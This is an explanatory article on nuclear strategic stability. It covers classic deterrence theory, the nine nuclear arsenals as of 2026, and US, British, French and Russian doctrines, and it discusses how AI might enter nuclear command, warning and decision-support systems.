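# Strategic stability among the nuclear powers, and how shared AI technology fits into it

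## Strategic stability: the basic ideas and the nine nuclear powers

Strategic stability, in the narrow sense, is a relationship between nuclear powers in which no side gains by using nuclear weapons first or by building more of them. American analysts developed the idea in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack by the other, and the two governments later used the term in their arms control documents. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They disagree about what stability means. Some use the word to cover much more than the incentives to strike first or build more weapons, and some barely use it.

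Several nuclear powers have much the same artificial intelligence (AI) methods, models and chips, whether they developed them in parallel, downloaded them or bought them. AI may help a state find a rival's hidden weapons, or help its leaders judge whether an attack is under way. These possibilities have reopened the subject of strategic stability, because concepts developed for bombers and missiles may not cover them.

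### From matching weapons to surviving an attack

In the 1950s, many Western politicians and commentators believed that hydrogen bombs had made a general war all but impossible, since each side could destroy the other. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought this reasoning was incomplete. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he argued that the weapons a country would have left after an attack matter more than the weapons it owns in peacetime.

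Wohlstetter used an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers were kept in ten separate places, each in a shelter that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb's crater, the chance of one surviving the attack on it would be about one in a million. Any plane already in the air would have to fly through an alert Soviet air defence. He also disputed the belief that a third of the American bomber force was always airborne. According to public testimony, the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time, and that figure included planes without bombs.

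Wohlstetter wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Strategists call this a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack on them. Wohlstetter listed six things a retaliatory force must do: operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An enemy can look for the weakest of the six and plan around it. Wohlstetter expected the Soviet threat to grow faster than it did, and by 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles. But strategists kept using his distinction between striking first and striking second.

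Thomas Schelling, an economist who also worked with RAND, studied how war could start even if neither side wanted one. Each side may fear that the other will attack, and become more afraid because it knows that the other has the same fear and might attack because of it. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow in this way through a "multiplier" effect, even between two players who reason correctly and understand the trap they are in. His remedy was forces that could safely wait. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he wrote that the United States needed weapons that would not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory when the lights start flashing".

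Each side therefore has an interest in how safe the other side's weapons are. Schelling concluded in his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that military cooperation with a potential enemy may improve a country's own military position. He and Morton Halperin developed this into a general theory in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which defines arms control as any military cooperation between adversaries that makes war less likely, limits the damage if it comes, or cuts the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament is only one way to pursue these aims, and it is sometimes a bad choice.

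Schelling illustrated that last point in *The strategy of conflict* with a treaty that limits missiles. For example, with round numbers, suppose each side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the treaty allows 200 missiles each, an attacker who fires all 200 leaves the victim with about 100, the minimum needed. If it allows 400 each, the same all-out attack leaves about 200, and the attacker would need about 800 missiles to reduce that to 100, so the higher limit is safer. People who measure danger by counting warheads find this hard to accept, and advocates of disarmament and advocates of stability still disagree about it.

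### The vocabulary

When both sides have a second-strike capability, each can inflict unacceptable damage on the other no matter who strikes first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability. It means leaving one's own population exposed on purpose, and not every government admits to wanting it. The main military alternative is counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system, not its cities. A state might want counterforce weapons to limit the damage if war comes anyway, but weapons good enough to do that also make the other side doubt that its own forces would survive.

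Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms race stability is the absence of pressure to enlarge or change one's arsenal in response to a rival. Two states can have one without the other. Rivals might build up their arsenals against each other for years, but with forces so well hidden that neither would be tempted to strike first. Another pair might hold their numbers level but keep most of their weapons on a few exposed airfields, which would give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

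Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or command systems, so that an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. A clear example is China's DF-26, a missile with a range of more than 3,000 kilometres that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China has about 300 DF-26 launchers and has given a third of them a nuclear role. An enemy trying to destroy conventional DF-26s in a conventional war could hit nuclear ones by mistake, and Chinese officers would have to guess whether the strike on them was deliberate. The same confusion can arise when nuclear and conventional units share a base. A state that sees a dual-capable missile coming also cannot tell which warhead it carries until it lands. Kristensen and Korda count five states with operational dual-capable missiles (China,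 India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) and seven with dual-capable aircraft.

### The first-strike threshold

Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, put the logic of surprise attack into a formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He imagined a government that could either strike or wait, and asked how likely an enemy attack would have to seem before striking became the better choice. He called this probability the "critical risk". A plainer name is the first-strike threshold.

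A simple version needs three quantities. Let q be the chance, as the government sees it, that the enemy will attack. Let Ls be the loss it suffers if the enemy strikes first, and Lr the loss it suffers from retaliation if it strikes first itself. If both sides wait, nobody loses anything. Waiting then costs Ls with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is q × Ls. Striking costs Lr. Striking first looks cheaper when

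q × Ls > Lr, that is, when q > Lr / Ls.

Ellsberg's own version is more general because it lets the value of peace vary. His threshold is the difference in value between peace and striking first, divided by the difference between peace and being struck first. If peace has a value of zero, this reduces to Lr / Ls.

If Ls is 100 and the enemy's retaliation would still cause a loss of 90, the threshold is 0.9, and a government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before striking first looked better than waiting. If the enemy's forces are so exposed that retaliation would cause a loss of only 20, the threshold is 0.2. A government in a bad crisis that puts the chance of attack at 0.3 has an expected loss of 30 from waiting in both cases. It would wait if the enemy were well protected, because striking would lead to a loss of 90. If the enemy were exposed, striking would look better because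 the loss would be only 20.

Lr depends on the weapons the enemy has left after a first strike. A state that leaves its bombers in the open therefore lowers its opponent's threshold for striking first and makes itself more likely to be attacked.

Ellsberg applied the scheme to a proposal then under discussion to place medium-range American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites where they would be slow to fire. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning, so they would add almost nothing to American retaliation, and the Soviet Lr would hardly change. But they would do great harm if the United States fired them first, so the Soviet Ls would rise. If it rose from 100 to 150 (the figures are only illustrative) while Lr stayed at 90, the Soviet threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. The American threshold would fall too, because the United States would have more to gain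 from striking first, and Soviet leaders who noticed this would have grounds to raise their estimate of q. The United States did station such missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey around that time. Ellsberg preferred submarines, airborne bombers and hardened or mobile missiles, which raise the enemy's Lr without adding much to the threat of a first strike.

He also wanted striking to be much worse for the Soviet Union than waiting, because American estimates of Soviet thinking might be wrong, a lost limited war or a political setback might make peace look worse to Moscow, and an officer might act without orders.

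Nobody has good numbers for Ls or Lr, and it is hard to believe that a leader would start a nuclear war because one number is larger than another. The formula also assumes one enemy, one kind of attack (all-out) and a decision-maker who feels no horror at going first. Ellsberg wrote that "at most, it is a machine for asking useful questions". It works fairly well for that, because the direction of an effect is often clear when its size is not. A technology can change Lr by exposing forces that used to be hidden, as a better way of tracking submarines would. It can also change q by shaping the warnings that leaders receive and how they judge them. A false alarm raises q, and a good sensor that shows no attack lowers it. AI could plausibly do any of these things.

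The formula also leaves out things that some governments count as part of stability, such as the state of political relations, the balance of conventional forces or the survival of the regime. A change can look destabilising to these governments even if q, Ls and Lr stay the same.

### The 1990 joint statement

The United States and the Soviet Union used the phrase "strategic stability" in official texts well before they defined it. In June 1979, in the *Joint Statement of Principles and Basic Guidelines for Subsequent Negotiations* on strategic arms, they reaffirmed that strengthening it was in both countries' interests. The first agreed official definition came on 1 June 1990, in a joint statement on future arms talks (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). It took the form of a list of objectives. The two governments agreed to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable,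 "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", and put offensive and defensive weapons into an appropriate relationship.

In Ellsberg's terms, more survivable forces mean a higher Lr for whoever attacks them. Defences belong on the list because a missile shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, which would lower Lr for the side with the shield. The statement also discusses reducing the concentration of warheads on delivery vehicles, and mentions heavy missiles and land-based missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, which let one missile send warheads to several targets). Kristensen and Korda explain that such missiles worry people because a single one can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. This makes it a tempting target, so a government in a crisis may feel that it has to fire its own before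 it loses them.

This bilateral definition came from two states with arsenals of roughly equal size and decades of negotiation behind them. Its language on first-strike incentives fits their relationship much better than it fits most other nuclear relationships.

### The nine arsenals

The warhead numbers and delivery systems below are for January 2026 and come from the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), the usual public source for the size of nuclear arsenals. Kristensen and Korda, who wrote its chapter on nuclear forces, work from open sources and say their figures are estimates. Governments have been publishing less, and the expiry of the last US–Russian arms treaty, New START, in February 2026 ended a regular supply of official data. The stockpile figures leave out retired warheads, and "deployed" means on missiles or at bases with operational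 forces. The last column summarizes what each government has declared.

| State | Warheads in stockpile | Of these, deployed | Main delivery systems | Declared policy on first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 land-based intercontinental missiles in silos; 14 missile submarines; bombers; bombs at bases in Europe | Keeps the option |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Intercontinental missiles in silos and on trucks; 13 missile submarines; bombers; many shorter-range weapons | Keeps the option; a 2024 revision appears to have widened the circumstances |
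| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines, at least one always at sea | Keeps the option; deliberately vague about when |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines; aircraft with cruise missiles | Keeps the option, in defence of its vital interests |
| China | 620 | 34 | Intercontinental missiles in silos and on trucks; DF-26 missiles; 6 missile submarines; bombers | No first use |
| India | 190 | 12 | Land-based missiles; aircraft; 3 missile submarines | No first use, with an exception for biological and chemical attack |
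| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | Land-based missiles, some of very short range; aircraft | No pledge; keeps the option |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | Land-based missiles, from short range to intercontinental | A 2022 law allows first use, including pre-emptive use |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | Aircraft; land-based missiles; probably cruise missiles on submarines | None; neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons |

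The stockpiles total about 9,745 warheads, and Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of them. Russia's stockpile is more than seventy times the size of North Korea's. Kristensen and Korda estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, meaning they are on ballistic missiles and ready to fire at short notice. Nearly all of those are Russian or American. The figures for deployed Chinese and Indian warheads are the least certain in the table. They rest partly on remarks by US officials about Chinese submarine patrols, and on signs that India has begun sending a submarine out with nuclear missiles aboard.

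The number of warheads a state deploys may matter as much as the number it has. By these estimates, Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its launchers, and China does the same with the great majority of its own. A state that does this cannot launch those warheads within minutes in a panic. But it has to start moving them when a crisis gets serious, and a rival that sees this may think it is preparing to attack. Stability between two such states depends on different things from stability between the United States and Russia.

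The nine nuclear powers also do not divide into neat pairs. India's longer-range missiles appear to be meant for China, while much of its planning still concerns Pakistan, and China builds its forces with the United States in mind. A step that one state takes to protect itself against a stronger rival can lower a weaker state's threshold for using nuclear weapons, even if the step was not aimed at that state. The formula leaves out this effect because it assumes a single enemy.

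### Command, warning and artificial intelligence

A state cannot retaliate with its nuclear weapons unless it can detect an attack, decide to respond, and pass on the order. The people and systems that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This is Wohlstetter's third hurdle. Failures at the other wartime hurdles would deprive a state of some of its weapons, but an NC3 failure could leave it unable to use any of them.

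The chain starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and ground radars that track the missile once it rises above the horizon. Analysts at a command centre compare the reports and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. They brief whoever has authority to order a launch, in most states the head of government or head of state. The order goes out with codes that prove it is genuine, over several independent links in case an attack has cut some of them. Crews at silos, on submarines or at air bases check the codes and carry out the order.

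China's new warning system can detect an intercontinental missile by satellite within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, according to a US Defense Department report cited by Kristensen and Korda. Large radars can probably then confirm the alert. The United States and Russia also require two independent kinds of sensor to confirm a warning before they treat it as valid, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

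NC3 affects both parts of the threshold. It produces much of the information leaders use to form q, and if an enemy could destroy it, the surviving weapons might never receive an order, so Lr would fall even if every missile were intact. Many of its satellites and radio links also serve conventional forces, which makes NC3 especially prone to entanglement.

Computers have worked in these systems for decades, mostly running rules that programmers wrote by hand. AI here has a narrower meaning: software that gets its abilities by training on data. To build an image classifier, for example, engineers show it thousands of satellite photographs in which a person has marked the missile launchers, and adjust it until it can mark launchers in new photographs. The classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose how high the score must be to count as a find. Lowering this threshold means the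 system misses fewer launchers but mistakes more lorries for them. Related programs look for unusual patterns in radar or sonar signals, or merge reports from many sensors into one picture.

Large language models, a more recent kind, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions, write code, and carry out tasks by operating other software. Their failures are harder to spot than a classifier's because their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Either kind can be part of a decision-support system, which is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a human who makes the decision.

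It is difficult to know from outside how much AI is already used in NC3, because all nine governments keep their command systems secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now helps develop and run many of these systems. They write that the working assumption is that AI is used mainly for support functions, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routinely monitoring nuclear forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

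## How the United States, Britain and France understand stability

American strategists mostly use the narrow sense of stability, which they divide into two parts by time. Crisis stability concerns the forces that exist today, and arms race stability concerns the forces that could exist in ten years. Both are about incentives, not friendship between the governments or the balance of conventional forces.

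The American concept of strategic stability has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first. Elbridge Colby, who co-edited *Strategic Stability: Contending Interpretations* for the US Army War College in 2013, proposed in that book that a situation is stable if no party has an incentive to use nuclear weapons except to defend its vital interests in extreme circumstances. Under this definition, which is wider than the narrow sense of stability, firing first out of fear of losing one's weapons counts as a failure of stability, but firing first to save an ally from defeat may not. The United States needs the exception because it has promised to defend dozens of countries, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Colby is now the Pentagon's under secretary for policy and is leading its current review of nuclear strategy.

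### A review without a public document

Every administration from Bill Clinton's to Joe Biden's carried out a Nuclear Posture Review, a formal study of what American nuclear weapons are for and which ones the country needs. The latest is from 2022. In 2024 the Pentagon used it to update its secret guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, and this year the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group.

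Colby explained the choice in August 2026 at the annual conference of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (Department of War, 2026), he said that the 2018 review had already dealt with declaratory policy, that the priority now is to deliver new weapons on time, and that the current review is "not designed to be a public-facing review". He also named two requirements that are in tension, secure second-strike forces and a credible nuclear guarantee for allies.

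The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 does little to explain the current American view of stability. According to Mondo's *Nova Nacionalna odbrambena strategija SAD*, a Bosnian news report, the strategy's nuclear passage links modernisation to deterrence and the management of escalation. Anyone seeking the current view has to piece it together from speeches, leaks and a four-year-old document.

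### Counterforce, allies and the strain on the concept

The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* describes three requirements of longstanding American strategy. Enough weapons must survive a large attack that catches the force off alert. The United States must be able to destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons if deterrence fails, an aim called damage limitation. And the president must have a range of smaller responses in case an enemy losing a conventional war uses a few nuclear weapons to escape defeat. The first requirement is Wohlstetter's. The other two are meant to make a war less disastrous and to protect allies, but they can undermine stability.

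The number of weapons needed for retaliation depends on how many would survive and how much damage they must do, so it need not rise each time the enemy builds another missile. The number needed for damage limitation does rise, which gives one side a reason to build more weapons when the other does. Suppose China had 400 warheads that could reach the United States, an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, and missile defences stopped half of the rest. Twenty would arrive. If China had 1,000 and nothing else changed, 50 would arrive, and the American strike would have to destroy 96 per cent to get back to 20. New silos are also new targets. If planners assign two warheads to each, 300 new silos would use up 600 warheads, about a third of those the United States has deployed. (All these figures except the last are illustrative.)

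Damage limitation also affects crises. To the extent that it works, it lowers Lr for the United States and with it the American first-strike threshold, so Chinese or Russian leaders have reason to raise their estimate of q. They also have more to lose by waiting, since their weapons might not survive. The Arms Control Association argues that damage limitation makes nuclear war more likely because it encourages an opponent who expects an attack to launch sooner.

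Supporters of counterforce respond by pointing to America's allies. Extended deterrence, the promise to use nuclear weapons on another country's behalf, is harder to believe than a promise to avenge an attack on oneself. An enemy might doubt that an American president would risk Chicago to save Tallinn. As the Arms Control Association (2026) summarises the argument in a newsletter of 24 August, proponents of nuclear superiority think that a state with the advantage at the highest level of violence can threaten limited nuclear use more credibly, because the enemy will not dare to escalate in response. On this view, perfect mutual vulnerability would make America's allies less safe, even though it would make the American homeland safer.

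The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research institute that generally favours a stronger nuclear force, argues that a posture able to retaliate massively may still fall short if it lacks credible regional options, ways of reassuring allies and the capacity to respond to surprises (NIPP, 2026). This addresses a real gap in the simple theory, which has two players and leaves out allies. But reassurance has no natural limit, because nobody can say how many warheads it would take to stop officials in Warsaw or Seoul from worrying. Analysts can at least estimate how many warheads would survive an attack.

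Colby instead favours offering the president more limited options. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that he considers local nuclear use in a regional war a greater danger than a surprise mass attack on the United States, because the consequences of a mass attack would deter any country capable of one. Surprise attack was the main concern of classic American theory. In line with Colby's view, the review reportedly plays down damage limitation and calls for more tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields and are meant for the battlefield.

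If the reports are accurate, the reduced emphasis on damage limitation would weaken the case for a larger strategic force. However, the additional tactical weapons would give a president more occasions on which using one might look reasonable. Colby has confirmed that declaratory policy will not change, so Washington still contemplates first use in emergencies. His case depends on limited use staying limited, which is untested because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

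### Should Washington accept mutual vulnerability with China?

China has long asked the United States to acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. Washington has traditionally refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). It came closer to acknowledging mutual vulnerability with Moscow in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which left both countries open to attack and stayed in force for thirty years.

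People who argue about accepting vulnerability often mean different things by "accepting". Vulnerability is a physical fact if enough Chinese warheads would still reach the United States after any American strike. A government can recognise that fact in its planning, by no longer trying to escape it, without saying so, or it can acknowledge it publicly. Someone can sensibly favour recognising it in planning and oppose acknowledging it publicly, or the reverse.

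The case for accepting mutual vulnerability with China starts from the growth of China's arsenal. The Atlantic Council reports an American projection of about 1,000 operational Chinese warheads by 2030 and possibly 1,500 by 2035, up from roughly 200 in 2020. Damage limitation was difficult against 200 warheads and is far more expensive against 1,000, and China can build more in reply. The Arms Control Association thinks that a larger American force would speed up building in the United States, China and Russia, and that Washington would have no plausible reason to match Chinese or Russian increases if it dropped damage limitation. Supporters of acceptance also hope that acknowledging mutual vulnerability would give Beijing a reason to discuss limits. This is the weakest part of their case, since Beijing could accept the concession and keep building.

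Opponents of declaring mutual vulnerability with China worry that Beijing might take greater risks with conventional forces around Taiwan or against Japan if it were confident it could retaliate against an American nuclear attack. They also worry that allies might read the declaration as a sign that Washington would not fight for them, and that some might then consider nuclear weapons of their own. Advocates of a larger force add that the United States might have to fight Russia and China at once, or fight one while the other took advantage, and that a force sized for Russia alone might leave too little for the second war.

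In August, Colby came close to recognising the fact. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, he said, neither will be able to "absolutely dominate" the other, as the Arms Control Association reported. The National Defense Strategy had already moved in this direction in January. *Trump admin's defence strategy softens tone on China, focuses on deterrence* (McBride and Judson, 2026) quotes its statement that the United States does not aim at "dominating, humiliating, or strangling China", although the strategy also directs the Pentagon to keep a favourable military balance in the Indo-Pacific. Some Republicans in Congress oppose the change. An unnamed congressional staffer told NBC News that it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with President Trump's wish to make the deterrent "great again".

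On the size of the American force, supporters of accepting vulnerability have the better argument, because escaping it gets harder with every silo China builds. The case for declaring that acceptance publicly is less clear, because the effect would depend on how Beijing, Tokyo and Taipei interpreted it. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the present state of the nuclear relationship between China and the United States more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design. Quiet restraint in planning avoids unsettling allies but may not reassure China, which cannot read American war plans.

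### British and French sufficiency

Britain and France have never had to choose between damage limitation and restraint, because they could not disarm Russia. For years the British government said that a submarine on patrol carried at most 40 warheads, less than 1 percent of Russia's stockpile. Britain and France cannot match Russia's arsenal either. But they can make sure that enough of their weapons always survive to cause damage no aggressor would accept, and they describe their forces in those terms. Britain calls its deterrent "minimum, credible, independent", and France speaks of strict sufficiency, the lowest level of arms that security requires.

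Sufficiency is a rule for one country's arsenal, but it contributes to stability between countries. A force kept at sea is hard to destroy and can wait before firing, as Wohlstetter and Schelling wanted. Its weakness is that it is concentrated in a few submarines. Britain may have only one at sea, so a way of tracking submarines would threaten the British force long before it threatened the American one.

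The minimum also depends on the enemy's defences. If 30 warheads have to arrive, Britain needs 40 when defences stop a quarter of those launched, and 60 when they stop half. In 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260 warheads, having earlier planned to cut it to 180, citing technological and doctrinal threats among its reasons. So a government that refuses to join an arms race can still end up building more warheads because of what its opponent builds.

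Britain has assigned its nuclear-armed submarines to NATO's defence since the 1962 Nassau agreement with the United States, and it draws their Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. Only the prime minister can authorise their use. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 reaffirmed these arrangements. That month the government also announced that it would buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots train to deliver American bombs. This would give Britain a part in the regional options that Colby wants to expand, and it makes British policy harder to describe as only a minimum force at sea.

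France built its own force partly because Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris. It stays out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, and its president alone decides on nuclear use. French doctrine rejects the idea of a limited nuclear battle. In a February 2020 speech, Emmanuel Macron described a single, non-repeatable nuclear warning that France might give an aggressor before a full strike. He also said that French vital interests have a European dimension. At the Île Longue submarine base in March 2026, he announced that France would increase its number of warheads and stop publishing the total. He offered European partners a larger role in exercises and possible temporary deployments of French nuclear aircraft. France is thus taking on a little of the problem that extended deterrence creates for Washington, with an arsenal less than a tenth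 the size of the American one.

NATO governments have said since 1974 that separate British and French forces strengthen deterrence. They argue that Moscow must estimate the intentions of three governments, and that even if it doubted Washington would respond, it could not be sure about London and Paris. Official statements tend to leave out the risk that, in a crisis, one of the three could take a step that the other two could not veto and that Moscow misread as the start of a joint attack. The Northwood Declaration of July 2025 reduced this risk slightly by stating that British and French forces remain independent but can be coordinated.

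### AI in the official documents

American officials have said the most about AI in nuclear forces, and they present it mainly as an aid to human decision-makers. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, told an intelligence conference in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analysis could give leaders an advantage in making decisions and help to integrate conventional and nuclear forces, but that AI must never make the decision itself. Helping leaders decide could improve crisis stability if it gave them a better estimate of q, but integrating conventional and nuclear forces could increase entanglement. The Biden administration had promised in the 2022 review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to decisions on nuclear use.

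Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, searched official, technical and industry sources for places where AI may already be entering American nuclear forces. Her list includes diagnostics for command and communications equipment, maintenance and planning for the B-52H bomber, data analysis and testing for the F-35, and the use of OpenAI models by the national laboratories, some of which design and maintain the warheads. Any large organisation might use software for much of this work. Saalman presents many of the items only as possible uses, so they may not be in service. She also notes that the missing posture review makes it hard to tell whether policy has changed, while the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan puts competitiveness ahead of regulation.

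Britain and France have published much less than the United States. Britain promised in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy to keep human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems, which leaves room for such use. That year Britain, France and the United States made a similar pledge of human control in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither Britain nor France has said publicly which nuclear tasks it would allow AI to perform.

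In 2019, Western specialists considered why nuclear-armed states might enter an arms race over machine learning and autonomy, and how adopting these technologies might change each state's calculations about stability. Their work appeared in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a SIPRI volume by Boulanin, Amadae, Avin and eleven other contributors. The volume covers Cold War automation, autonomy in Russian nuclear forces and armed drones. An AI arms race could begin on suspicion alone, because a government can count a rival's silos by satellite but cannot inspect its software.

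Since language models arrived, much of the discussion has moved from machines that act to machines that advise. Experts have also become more willing to ask for legal limits. The Arms Control Association reported that a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates and policy experts at the Vatican, which AI researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended, called for a treaty against the "reckless" integration of AI into nuclear operations. The participants also wanted protection against AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear infrastructure and regular reviews of the weaknesses in nuclear forces. American officials describe AI as a way to make better, faster decisions, and so far they have offered to limit it through policy statements, which a later administration can rewrite.

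## How Russia understands stability

Russia inherited the 1990 definition from the Soviet Union, and its leaders kept using similar language with the United States for three decades. In June 2000, Vladimir Putin and Bill Clinton agreed that the capability for deterrence was still a key aspect of stability (*Russia-United States Joint Statement on Principles of Strategic Stability*, The American Presidency Project, 2000). As late as June 2021, Putin and Joe Biden presented predictability in the strategic sphere as a shared goal (*Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia*, The American Presidency Project, 2021).

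But Russian governments and strategists use "stability" in a wider sense. They think it also depends on missile defence, long-range conventional precision weapons, weapons in space, cyberattacks, alliances near Russia's borders and the general state of political relations. Some of these could weaken Russia's ability to retaliate, so an American using the narrow sense can recognise them as problems too, but the two sides disagree about the rest.

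### Parity and missile defence

Russian governments have also treated parity, a rough equality of strategic nuclear forces with the United States, as part of stability. Dmitri Trenin, a retired Russian officer who served on the staff of the Soviet delegation at the Geneva arms talks, gives the history in an essay for the Carnegie Moscow Center, which he then directed. The Soviet Union reached parity by the late 1960s. Russia regarded the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as a cornerstone of stability, and when the United States left it in 2002, Russia started work on weapons that could get past American defences.

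Parity also gives Russia status. Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, describes a nuclear arsenal on a par with America's as a key part of Moscow's leverage over Washington, because Russia is so much weaker economically and technologically. A government that wanted only to survive an attack and retaliate could keep far fewer weapons, as Britain and France do.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Putin approved that November, commits Russia to keeping its nuclear forces at a level "sufficient" for deterrence and able to cause unacceptable damage under any circumstances. This stated standard is close to French sufficiency, and the document does not use the word "parity". Russia has pursued parity mainly through treaties that set equal ceilings for both sides.

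### The joint statements with China

Russia has set out its wider concept most fully together with China. Putin and Xi Jinping signed their first joint statement devoted to global strategic stability in Beijing on 25 June 2016, and the two countries sent it to the UN the next month (United Nations, *Letter dated 8 July 2016 from the representatives of China*, 2016). In it they called the purely nuclear idea of strategic stability outdated, according to China Daily's *全球战略稳定 (quánqiú zhànlüè wěndìng)* (2016). They also accused some states and alliances of seeking a decisive advantage in military and related technology (Shine, *China, Russia agree strategic stability vow*), and objected to Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional weapons (United Nations, 2016).

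In a second statement, reproduced in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019), Russia and China criticised the American decision to leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. They also warned that military use of new science and technology might harm strategic stability, and they wanted the UN to consider legal rules for such use.

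The most detailed statement of Russia's view is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), signed in Moscow on 8 May 2025. It puts the expansion of alliances close to other nuclear powers' borders near the top of its list of risks. The military complaint that follows is about a strategy in which an attacker would use precision conventional weapons, perhaps mixed with nuclear ones, to destroy most of an opponent's forces, and then rely on missile defence to stop the rest. As an invented example, a shield that could stop 100 warheads would let through 1,400 of 1,500, but only 50 if a disarming strike had left the victim with 150.

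The table sorts the Russian concerns by how much of each an analyst using the narrow sense would accept.

| Concern | When it matters in the narrow sense | What the wider sense adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | If it could stop the warheads left after a first strike | Freedom to threaten others from behind a shield |
| Conventional precision weapons | If they could destroy silos, mobile launchers or command posts | The power to win a conventional war |
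| Weapons in space | If they could blind early-warning satellites or intercept missiles | Military superiority in general |
| Cyberattacks | If they could reach NC3 | Damage to power grids and the economy |
| Alliances near Russia | If they brought missiles within a few minutes' flight of Russian forces or leaders | Political pressure and lost influence |
| A rival's technological lead | Only through the weapons or sensors it produces | The lead itself |

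Russian analysts often argue in terms from the middle column. For example, *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, from PIR Center, a Russian institute that studies arms control, treats hypersonic missiles as dangerous because they improve counterforce and could set off an arms race.

The right-hand column also has practical effects. In 2025 Russia and China said that efforts to reduce nuclear risks cannot last while some participants encroach on others' core interests. A government that takes this position can refuse to discuss warheads until the other side gives way on alliances or Ukraine. In May 2026 Putin and Xi widened the political complaint, warning of growing "hegemonism and bloc confrontation" in a declaration quoted in Sputnik's *Putin, Xi Adopt Joint Statement on Deepening Russia-China Ties* (2026).

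Russia has not always kept to the standards in these statements. In 2019 it joined China in asking nuclear powers to bring home all the nuclear weapons they had deployed abroad, but its 2024 policy provides for central command of Russian nuclear weapons outside Russia. Russia and China also differ on when to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2022) found that "active defence" in Chinese doctrine means retaliation after a nuclear attack, while the Russian version suggests pre-emption, even against non-nuclear aggression.

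### Golden Dome and the end of New START

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan to defend the United States against missiles of every kind, including Russian and Chinese ones, with interceptors on the ground and in space. Russia and China said in 2025 that the plan amounted to a complete refusal to recognise the link between offensive and defensive arms. Japan Today's *Xi and Putin unite to criticize U.S* reports that they repeated their objection at the May 2026 summit and criticised Washington for letting New START expire that February. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, but Trump did not respond.

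New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In Russia's view, the treaty's expiry removed the last written recognition of parity just as the United States was starting to build a missile defense system that could make parity matter less. Russia could respond by building more missiles, or missiles that are harder to intercept, which American planners would have to count as new threats.

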